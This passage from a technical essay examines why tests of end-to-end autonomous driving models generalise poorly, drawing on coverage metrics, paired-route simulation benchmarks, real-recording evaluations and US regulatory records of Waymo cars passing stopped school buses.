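All these reductions in testing depend on module boundaries. In an end-to-end model without a fixed interface, low sun may change the planned path directly, and its effect may depend on the gap to another car. Testers must therefore vary the sun and the gap together, and they lose the entire 20- to 130-fold reduction. Even for modular systems, Amersbach and Winner acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that separate tests can fully replace tests of the whole system.

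### Failures that the scenario parameters do not describe

Training can make a model depend on any pattern that helps it reproduce the driving in its data. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) examines a learned planner that steers around construction obstacles in CARLA. When the researchers moved the obstacle out of the car's lane, the planner still swerved. When they left the obstacle in place but removed the traffic cones behind it, the planner didn't react, because it had learned to respond to the cones.

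The planner receives a description of objects instead of camera images, so poor vision can't explain the error. If the cones were always there, a tester could vary the obstacle's position and the car's speed in small steps and the planner could pass every test. The researchers expect that training on more varied obstacles would reduce the problem.

A model's behavior can also depend on whether its training data included the place where it is driving. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares models trained with and without drives through the test locations. At a wide Boston intersection without lane markings, two models trained on drives there followed the path of those drives and scored 0.90 out of 1. When trained without that location, one model turned right, out of the drivable area, and scored 0, while the other drifted left and scored 0.84. At a Las Vegas hotel driveway with an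 unusually tight curve, both models drove well when trained on that location. When trained without it, one hit a parked car and the other cut the curve but hit nothing.

These individual examples show that a model that passes a test at a familiar intersection may not pass at a similar one elsewhere, even if every scenario parameter is the same. They can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

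Some learned models do have clear thresholds. Bulat and colleagues narrowed a gap between two parked cars from 3.64 meters until it closed. TFv6, a learned agent, changed its decision at a definite width and stopped in all 12 runs in which the gap was too narrow. Testing TFv6 at one width therefore gives good evidence about other widths on the same side of the threshold. BridgeDrive, another learned agent, tried to drive through at every width and hit the parked cars in all 12 of its runs with too narrow a gap.

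Agents that reliably stopped for a narrow gap between parked cars rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic. Stopping in one class of scenarios therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a general rule about gaps. Bulat and colleagues also designed tests to separate appearance from geometry, in which 14 different roadside objects each intrude by half a meter. An agent that used only geometry would respond to all 14 the same way.

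### Coverage of neurons and training data

Developers could measure coverage inside the network instead of choosing external parameters. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activity exceeds a chosen level in at least one test. The paper presented this as a better measure than the share of code lines executed, since most inputs to a neural network run the same lines. A standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks.

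Later research questioned whether higher neuron coverage leads to better tests or models. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that coverage scores were a poor indicator of how many faults a set of tests revealed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found no significant difference in quality between networks retrained on examples designed to raise neuron coverage and networks retrained on examples designed without that aim.

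Some findings are more favorable to coverage. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests covering more of a network's critical pathways failed more often, although the networks it studied classified small images rather than driving. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), reports a positive link between surprise coverage and error detection. Surprise coverage compares the network's activity in a test with its activity on training data. The 2021 study found no significant link for one version of surprise coverage.

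A refined metric can also lack basic properties of coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines neural coverage, which measures how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score can fall as tests are added. It also has no maximum that developers could use to decide when to stop testing.

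Another option is to measure how well the training data covers the situation a car is in. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, describe scenes by features such as an intersection, a roundabout or a vehicle ahead. Their competence score is

competence = min(n, c) / n × (1 − complexity)

Here c is the number of training scenes with the same combination of features, n is the number considered sufficient, and complexity ranges from 0 to 1. If c is 500, n is 2,000 and complexity is 0.4, the score is (500 / 2,000) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.15.

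Braat and colleagues trained a planner on driving data from Singapore and tested it on data from Boston. Higher competence scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only between −0.09 and −0.10, so the score explained about 1% of the variation in error. The planner sometimes predicted the right path in an unfamiliar scene. The researchers also suggest that their nine basic features may have left out things that affected performance. Testers face the same difficulty when they choose scenario parameters.

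### Proving what happens between tests

Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to cover a region without sampling it, can also apply to neural networks. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied it to networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They took a clear image and an image with fog, darkness or low sun from the same position, then defined all the blends between them:

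image(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image), for s from 0 to 1

The verifier calculates limits on the steering for every value of s at once. The following invented network, with two neurons, shows how this works:

a = max(0, s)

b = max(0, s − 0.5)

steering error = a − 2b, in degrees

The error is zero at s = 0 and s = 1, so the car would pass tests in clear air and full fog. At s = 0.5, the error is half a degree. The verifier finds limits on the error by passing the whole range of s through the network, without testing individual values. Since a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, the error must lie between −1 and 1 degree. These limits are correct but wider than necessary. Splitting the range of s in half gives exact limits of 0 and 0.5 degrees for the lower half, and further splits tighten the limits for the upper half.

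Ghalan and colleagues found a similar gap in one of their networks. It would have passed if they had checked only the conditions used in the driving tests, but its worst case was at an intermediate strength that those tests didn't include. They judged steering errors by whether the car would leave its lane. At 20 miles an hour, with 67 centimeters to spare on each side, the largest acceptable error lasting about 1.9 seconds was about 0.84 degrees.

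The method is still far from verifying a complete driving model. The largest network had 101,888 neurons and controlled only the steering. Larger networks take more computation to verify, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate them and verified only the small ones. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on a Japanese industry summit, says that the in-car version of NVIDIA's driving model has about two billion parameters. Neurons and parameters are different units, but the difference in scale is very large. The proof also covers only the defined blends, which may not match real fog of intermediate density. Ghalan and colleagues had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random.

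### Why passes do not carry over to a new version

After changing ordinary software, engineers can rerun only the tests the change could affect. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that this works only if changes have local effects, which is not the case in autonomous systems.

Module boundaries make the effects of an update easier to check. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes replaying recorded images through an updated traffic-light detector and comparing its outputs with the old ones. If the outputs match, the planner receives the same information about the lights as before. An end-to-end model uses the same weights in many situations, so retraining it on one kind of scenario can affect how it handles others.

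*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that an old model got right and a new one gets wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that retraining a classifier on additional data can produce many negative flips.

In *DriveAnchor*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in a driving system from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. They fine-tuned its path generator to avoid stationary obstacles and ran 21,082 simulated cases before and after.

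| Result before fine-tuning | Passed afterwards | Failed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (9,441 cases) | 8,687 | 754 |
| Failed (11,641 cases) | 969 | 10,672 |

The updated system passed 215 more cases than the old version, but it failed about 8% of the cases the old version had passed. Developers who added the new passes to the old ones would claim 10,410 passes, when the updated system had only 9,656. Some results may have changed because of variation between runs, and rerunning the old version would help to measure that variation.

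Replacing one part of a learned system with an equally good part can make the system perform much worse. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a perception network twice with the same design and data but different random starting weights. The two versions mapped the surroundings with about the same accuracy. But when the researchers connected the second version to a driving policy trained with the first, the average driving score in a right-turn and merging scenario fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100.

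The two networks represented the same surroundings with different internal numbers, and the policy worked only with the numbers it had trained on. An accuracy test of the new perception network would not have revealed this. A small translation layer between that network and the policy restored the score to 98.51. The policy did not need retraining, but developers still had to test the combination to find the problem and confirm the repair.

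Training can also worsen the skill it targets. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained AutoVLA, a driving model, to avoid pedestrians emerging from behind parked vehicles. In tests where the model's output didn't affect what it saw next, the share of cases with no predicted collision rose from 26% to 58%. But when the model controlled a simulated car, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36% before training. Two further rounds of training, in which the model controlled the car, reduced the collision rate to 12%.

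Luo and colleagues later avoided large losses when they trained two models to obey stop signs and mixed in data from the original driving task. The share of pedestrian cases without a predicted collision fell from 58% to 57% in AutoVLA and from 77% to 73% in ReCogDrive. Developers can also keep tests for faults they have already found. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) generates variations of a known failure for engineers to rerun after an update. These tests can show whether an old fault persists, but they aren't designed to find new faults elsewhere.

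The safest response is to rerun the whole catalog. Turing, a Japanese developer of end-to-end driving, builds and tests more than 200 models a month, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special. If each of the 100,000 tests in the previous section's example took one second, testing 200 models would occupy eight machines for a month. Repetition on this scale is feasible for simulated tests but not for road tests.

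Reusing the same tests to choose among models can also favor a model that passed by luck. A model that averages three failures in 100,000 random tests has a 5% chance of passing them all. Among 200 such models with independent results, about ten would pass them all. Developers therefore need fresh tests for the model they select. Luo and colleagues, for example, kept a sealed test set that they did not use in their training decisions.

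### Generalization, intermediate outputs and hybrid designs

Supporters of end-to-end driving can reply that a model trained on enough varied data may handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for. At the summit, Turing showed its system driving on snowy roads and in places for which it had received no additional training. These demonstrations suggest that learned driving can generalize, but they don't provide a failure rate. In the tests by Bulat and colleagues, the rule-based agent was more accurate than the best learned agent, at 0.74 compared with 0.60. Always stopping would score 0.5. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tests generalization by changing one aspect of a familiar route.

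Better generalization would lower the overall failure rate but would not necessarily make the remaining failures easier to find. A learned model could be safer than a rule-based one and still need more tests to show it, because its developers have less basis for predicting how it will behave in untested cases.

Many end-to-end models also produce intermediate outputs that developers can inspect. Guan and colleagues describe UniAD, which combines detection, tracking, mapping and prediction with planning in a single trained system. Developers can check whether it detected a pedestrian before checking whether it planned a safe path. NVIDIA says its Alpamayo 2 Super model produces a written explanation with each path, which helps engineers trace a failure to perception, reasoning or action. But a correct detection or explanation doesn't guarantee that the path depends on it. PlanT 2.0, for example,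 received the obstacle in its input and still responded to the cones.

Hybrid designs add conventional software to rely less on a learned model. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a separate, safety-certified system for perception and planning. Each system proposes a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time. A consultant from PwC told the summit that combinations of rules and end-to-end AI had become the mainstream approach. In Meituan's production system, rule-based software rejects paths that fail checks for vehicle motion or collision risk, and a rule-based planner takes over if no path passes.

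Engineers can test such checks against known thresholds, which restores some of the benefit of modular testing. The checks provide less protection if they fail in the same situations as the learned model. For example, if the model proposes a dangerous path in 1 of 1,000 scenarios, the checker misses 1 in 100 dangerous paths, and the errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through in 1 of 100,000 scenarios. But if half of the model's errors come from glare that also makes the checker miss the danger, the rate is about 1 in 2,000.

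Retraining the model can change this overlap even if the checker stays the same. Tests of the checker's rules would still apply, but its measured miss rate might not, because the new model may make different errors. Developers would then have to test the model and checker together again.

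## Tests of end-to-end driving models in unfamiliar scenarios

The examples in the previous section show that a learned model can pass one test and fail a similar one. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly in simulation, by changing scenarios the models were trained on.

### Why familiar tests can mislead

Researchers often compare end-to-end models on *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car, so its actions affect what it encounters next. The benchmark provides 10,000 short clips of expert driving for training, covering 44 types of scenario, such as cut-ins and detours, in 23 kinds of weather and 12 simulated towns. The test consists of 220 routes of about 150 meters, five for each of the same 44 types.

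The benchmark reports a success rate and a driving score. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes in time without breaking a traffic rule. The driving score gives partial credit by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that completes 90% of a route and runs two red lights, each with a factor of 0.7, scores 90 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 44.1.

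The test routes differ from the training clips but repeat the same types of scenario in the same towns. The clips contain more than 200 examples of each type on average. If every construction site in the test has the same warning sign, a model that has learned to change lanes whenever that sign appears will pass, and so will a model that has learned to avoid anything blocking its lane. Their scores won't show which rule each has learned. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) therefore calls Bench2Drive more of a "training" benchmark, comparable to driving in a familiar area.

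Scores on it have risen quickly. The best model Jia and colleagues tested in 2024 got a driving score of 43. *LEAD* (2026) reports 95 for TFv6, one of the learned agents that Bulat and colleagues tested with narrowing gaps. A rule-based expert with access to the simulator's own data scores 97.

### A hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive*, published in April 2026, measures how much of this performance depends on familiar scenarios. It uses 100 pairs of routes in one large CARLA town, with an average route length of 219 meters. Both routes in a pair have the same location and surrounding traffic. The familiar route uses standard CARLA content, while the shifted route introduces a change from one of 17 new scenario classes, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. The benchmark's rules forbid training on the new scenarios.

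The researchers tested seven learned models and averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds. One of the models uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances.

| Model | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on shifted routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| ORION | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
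| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object data from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The learned models' success rate fell from 63% to 48%. The average relative drop was 22.8%.

The rule-based expert's performance barely dropped. It completed nearly all the shifted routes, so impossible routes can't explain most of the learned models' failures. This doesn't show that rules generalize better than learning, because the researchers had extended the expert's rules to handle the new scenarios, and it received exact information from the simulator instead of sensor data.

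The pairs also separate the effect of the shift from other differences between benchmarks. ORION's driving score falls from 77.8 on Bench2Drive to 53.0 on the familiar routes and 51.2 on the shifted ones, so most of its loss must come from something other than the shift, such as the different town or routes. SimLingo's score falls from 85.1 to 82.6 and then 71.7, so most of its loss comes from the shift. HiP-AD has the highest Bench2Drive score of the models that use sensors, at 86.8, but SimLingo and TransFuser++ both score higher than it does on the shifted routes.

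### Which changes cause failures

*Fail2Drive* groups the new classes into four categories and examines the four models that do best on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate, so a model that succeeds on no route scores zero.

| What the shift changes | Example | Average change in combined score |
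|---|---|---|
| Something that should not affect driving | A construction site beside the car's lane | −4% |
| The look of something to brake or stop for | A stop sign with stickers on it | −7% |
| The look or layout of something to steer around | A construction site without its warning sign | −34% |
| The behavior required | A completely blocked road | −54% |

The models did fairly well at braking for things that looked unfamiliar. Snow or stickers on stop signs didn't affect three of the four. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop-sign infractions in 33% of these scenarios, up from 6%, because it stopped too far from the line. The models had more trouble with animals whose shape was unlike a person's. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD responded correctly more often to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles.

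The models were much less reliable at steering around obstacles. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from a construction site, the combined score of TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 and SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones but left the sign. This confirms, in closed-loop driving, the dependence on cones described in the previous section. With unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, none of the four models scored above 23, even though these were large and clearly visible to the camera and the lidar.

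In the standard CARLA scenarios, a car can always get past an obstacle. In some of the new scenarios, trucks, vans or hay bales block the road completely, and the car should stop and wait 60 seconds until the obstacle disappears. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its combined score in these scenarios, although its input included the exact position of every obstacle. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7%. In one run, it detected the vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed and crashed into it.

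In the most extreme class, a large wall stands across the road. On four of the five routes, the wall displays a picture of a road, and on the fifth it is plain brick. All four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to zero, so they failed even on the brick wall route. SimLingo tried to change lanes around one wall and hit it. At another, it planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle there. TransFuser++ also failed to react, although it uses lidar, which measures the distance to the wall and which a picture should not affect.

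Few drivers will encounter a painted wall, but crashed trucks and fallen trees do block real roads, and people commonly walk in the lane where there is no pavement. When a group of pedestrians walked ahead of the car, SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and the car hit them in 87% of runs. The model's text output often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

### How far a pass carries over

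Premise 2 of the coverage argument is that tested cases are representative of untested cases of the same class. The paired routes test this directly. The relative fall in success from familiar to shifted routes is the minimum share of familiar passes that were paired with a failure on the shifted version. If a model passes 80 familiar routes and 60 shifted ones, it failed the shifted version of at least 20 of the 80 routes it passed in familiar form, or 25%. The share is higher if any of the 60 shifted passes are on routes where the model failed the familiar version.

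On average, the seven models in *Fail2Drive* therefore failed the shifted version of at least 22.8% of the familiar routes they passed. However, the pairs in the four classes that require new behavior do not test premise 2, because the familiar route lacks the hazard that makes the behavior necessary. For example, a route with a blocked road or a wall is paired with the same road with nothing on it, and developers would not offer a pass on an empty road as evidence that a car stops for a wall. Failures in these classes are evidence about premise 1, the completeness of the catalog, because they show what can happen when neither the training data nor the tests include a type of situation.

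The changes in appearance and layout are a fairer test of premise 2, because both routes in a pair require the same maneuver. A catalog might well put construction sites with and without a warning sign in the same class, but TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 can get completely different results on the two. When the car only had to brake, however, a model that passed one route in a pair often passed the other too. Premise 2 can therefore be reasonable for one class and poor for another, even for the same model.

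Developers could divide a class whenever they find such a failure, as Cheng and Yan propose. This works for a construction site with a few standard parts but is harder for unfamiliar obstacles, because almost any object could be lying in the road.

### Ordinary hazards

In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested more common situations. They built 100 scenarios for CARLA: 75 with work zones based on a state transportation authority's guidelines, 10 with people running or standing in the car's path, and 15 with people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. They ran two models, TFv6 and SimLingo, without retraining them. The work zones were in towns from the models' training data.

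On Bench2Drive, TFv6 had a driving score of 94.7 and SimLingo had 85.1. On the new scenarios, TFv6 fell to 40.0 and SimLingo to 41.0, so TFv6 no longer had a lead.

| Scenario type | Scenarios | TFv6 success | SimLingo success | TFv6 runs with a collision | SimLingo runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 35% | 40% | 36% | 45% |
| Jaywalking | 10 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
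| Hidden road users | 15 | 47% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| All | 100 | 37% | 48% | 43% | 45% |

Not all these failures were dangerous. TFv6 got stuck on 33 of the 100 routes and SimLingo on 19. Bad weather was a major problem for SimLingo, which relies on cameras. It hit fixed objects on 16 of the 33 routes set on stormy nights, compared with 6 of the 34 set on clear days. TFv6, which also has lidar and radar, did no worse in storms. Bad weather can't explain most of the red-light violations, since seven of the nine routes with violations were in clear daylight.

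These scenarios have no matching familiar versions, so the drop in scores combines the effects of unfamiliarity and greater difficulty. Sahu and colleagues also report no expert result, which would show how many of the collisions a good driver could have avoided. In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. SimLingo hit the child at 36 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child became visible. At that speed, a car travels about 6.5 meters in 0.65 seconds, which is roughly its stopping distance on a dry road with immediate full braking. Once the child was visible, SimLingo could hardly have stopped in time, although it could have been driving more slowly. TFv6, which had 1.2 seconds, braked, accelerated again and hit the child at 21 km/h.

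### Newer models and scale

*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results on the paired routes for five models that the original comparison did not include. The method, also called BLUE, is a small addition to SimLingo that determines at each frame whether the model should write out its reasoning before acting. The last column compares each model's failure rate on shifted routes with its failure rate on familiar routes.

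| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on shifted routes | Relative change | Failure rate on shifted routes, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17.2% | 1.5 |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.6% | 1.9 |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | −29.8% | 2.6 |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.3% | 4.4 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% | 5.0 |

The newer models succeed on an average of 67% of unfamiliar routes, compared with 48% for the original seven. But their average relative fall in success from familiar to unfamiliar routes is 22.0%, almost the same as before. The last column matters more for estimating the failure rate. ORION failed on 48% of familiar routes and 54% of shifted ones, so its familiar results were a fairly good guide. BridgeDrive failed on 5% of familiar routes and 25% of shifted ones, so a developer who relied on its familiar results would underestimate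 its failures on the shifted routes by a factor of five. Familiar tests can become a worse guide to a model's failures elsewhere as its results on those tests approach perfect.

It is unclear whether more training data would close the gap. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) report in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* that their model, BevAD, improved strongly with more data, but they measured this on Bench2Drive, where the test repeats the training scenarios. BevAD has one of the smaller gaps in the table, but its design also differs from the other models', which could explain the smaller gap. TFv6 and the older TransFuser++ are easier to compare because they belong to the same family of models. TFv6 had a higher success rate on shifted routes (70.7%, against 61.1% for TransFuser++) but a slightly larger relative fall (24.3% against 22.2%).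 SimLingo, which builds on a model pretrained on large amounts of text and images, had the largest fall of the sensor-based models in *Fail2Drive*.

Adding conventional software has narrowed the gap much more. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) leaves the driving models unchanged and builds a layer of software around them. A small vision-language model proposes tasks, such as passing an obstacle. The software then measures how far the obstacle extends and how much road is free, and plans a path from these measurements. The calculation is therefore the same for a van and a pile of hay bales, provided the perception system detects them. With this layer, BridgeDrive's success rate rose from 95% to 99% on familiar routes and from 75% to 94% on shifted ones. SimLingo's rose from 55% to 89% on shifted routes.

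The developers used 68 of the benchmark's 200 routes to improve the final system, so the shifted routes were not a fully independent test of it. An earlier version, which they froze before working on any of these routes, provides better evidence. Over familiar and shifted routes together, it raised the success rate of another model, AutoMoT, from 64% to 82%, compared with 89% for the final system. On the 132 routes that the developers had set aside, the final system raised AutoMoT's success rate from 69% to 95%. The improvement therefore extends beyond the routes they worked on, although they may have learned about the benchmark's general style from those routes. On a separate benchmark of 36 longer routes, which Huang and colleagues kept entirely out of development, AutoMoT's driving score rose from 25 to 52.

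### Recordings of rare events

Real recordings don't have the artificial look of a simulator. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 scenarios over two years of driving in cities and suburbs and on highways. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, focuses on road closures, accidents, construction zones, night driving and bad weather.

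This is an open-loop test because a recording can't respond to the car. The model plans a path, and the researchers compare it with reference paths. The score runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the expert. A safe path scores at most 4 if it ignores the navigation instruction and at most 7 if its speed is wrong.

Open-loop results can be misleading. In the original Bench2Drive tests, UniAD's planned paths were an average of 0.73 meters from the expert's, compared with 1.01 meters for DriveAdapter's, but UniAD completed only 10% of the closed-loop routes, while DriveAdapter completed 31%. The score Wagner and colleagues use is more informative than distance alone, but its correlation with closed-loop driving scores was 0.59 in one comparison, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

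The comparison covered three models that plan a path directly and four reasoning models, which also generate an explanation of their intended actions. The direct models scored between 2.7 and 3.5. The table shows the reasoning models' scores.

| Model | Score | Score without the reasoning | Scenarios in which the path matched every stated action | Disagreements in which the stated actions were better |
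|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.1 | 3.3 | 29% | 86% |
| OneVL | 3.9 | 3.9 | 39% | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 16% | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 14% | 38% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalize better to rare situations than direct models. Three of the four reasoning models did, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below two of the direct models. The reasoning itself probably did not produce the advantage, since removing it hardly changed the scores. The models also differ in other ways, such as their training data, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

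The stated actions and the planned path often disagreed. A model's output might list slowing down and steering left as its actions, but give a path that goes straight ahead at constant speed. Across ten models, including general-purpose ones such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, the path contradicted at least one stated action in 50% to 97% of scenarios. For eight of the ten, a path computed from the stated actions with a simple model of the car's motion scored better than the driving model's own path. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, which had the best paths, though these rarely matched their stated actions. Making the reasoning of these two models nonsensical worsened their paths only moderately. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a car would also pass the next similar test.

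### Other cities

A move to another city changes the look of the streets, the road layout and the behavior of other drivers at once. *CityGen* (2026) describes the resulting loss of performance as often severe. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the SparseDrive model only on recordings from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The average error of its planned path was 0.61 meters in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 meters in Singapore. The share of planned paths that led to a collision rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Adapting the model during the test recovered 10% to 36% of the lost accuracy, depending on the district.

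Adaptation may not require recordings of local drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved driving policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, and the adapted versions did substantially better than the originals. *RoCA* (2025) reports a training method that makes a model more robust in a new city even without adaptation. But developers would have to test an adapted model again because it is a new version.

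Closed-loop results come only from simulated towns, and they can be much worse. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares three methods trained in one small CARLA town. In four other towns, their average success rates were between 6% and 14%. The method with the lowest success rate also had the slowest collisions, averaging 5 km/h, compared with 11 km/h for the other two, so comparing success rates alone can miss a difference in safety.

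Given these results, developers of a learned model need separate evidence for each city, or a reason to believe that the differences don't matter.

### From research models to commercial cars

CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and *Fail2Drive* limits its claims to simulation. It argues that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. Whether it is necessary is debatable, because a model trained on real images could fail in CARLA just because the images look artificial. That would not explain the gap between paired routes, since the images are equally artificial in both.

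The simulator may still exaggerate the gap. Construction sites in CARLA follow a standard layout, so a model can learn to rely on the warning sign and almost never be wrong during training. Real construction sites vary much more, so a model trained on many of them has less opportunity to learn this shortcut. Commercial developers can also collect far more varied data than the researchers behind most of these models, and some add rule-based checks. None of the models tested on the paired routes is a complete commercial driving system, so the 22.8% is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a robotaxi. Wagner and colleagues did test Alpamayo 2, a model from NVIDIA, which supplies carmakers. It scored highest on real recordings, but only about 5 out of 10.

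The figure is also not a failure rate for real traffic, because the researchers chose changes they expected to be revealing and nobody has estimated how often each one occurs on the road. Some results depend on very few cases. The wall class has five routes, and 100 pairs across 17 classes averages about six per class. This is enough to find a dependence on traffic cones, which shows up as a fall from 100 to 0, but a difference of a few points in one class could be due to chance.

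## Failures of automated cars on public roads

Simulated tests can show which changes confuse a driving model, but not which failures occur in traffic. In the United States, the best public evidence of those failures comes from filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report, which gives its own account of the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy. For a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, the remedy may be a software update or a limit on where the cars drive. NHTSA also publishes a notice when it opens an investigation, based on reports it has not yet checked.

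### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and the stop sign on its side is extended. On September 22, 2025, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a bus that was letting students off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing the extended stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

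In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behavior to a software update that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The update was released on August 20, and most cars received it in mid-September. According to Waymo, the cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

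This is a documented failure of premise 5, that the system tested is the system deployed. Waymo changed its prediction method, which affected a rule about buses that had worked acceptably with the old method. Any school-bus tests from before August no longer applied. The car also slowed or stopped correctly before failing some seconds later, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass.

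Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, while analyzing a rise in such incidents. The company validated a fix and installed it between November 5 and 17. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, all between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The failure rate per stopped school bus must have been far higher, because a car encounters few stopped school buses in a million miles.

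*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from a NHTSA official to Waymo, cites 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. Five happened after Waymo told the district in a letter of November 5 that updates were in place, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since installation took until November 17. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do.

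*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of a later incident with a different immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody was hit.

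The remote assistant was part of the system in use, so this incident bears on premise 4, that the system behaves in the test as it would in use. A test in which the assistant always answers correctly can't show what happens after a wrong answer. Developers would also have to test how often assistants misread camera images, and whether the car should follow an answer that contradicts its sensors.

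On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether Waymo's software update had adequately addressed school bus safety violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished the update. The query will also look for the causes of these later incidents. It is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

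Even if most of the incidents came after the update, the failure rate may have fallen, because the period after it was much longer. If there were 45 incidents in the nine weeks between mid-September and November 17, 2025, and 55 in the 50 weeks from then until the query opened, the rate would have fallen from 5 a week to 1.1 a week. Adjusting for school holidays would make the improvement smaller, and adjusting for growth in the fleet would make it larger. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change.

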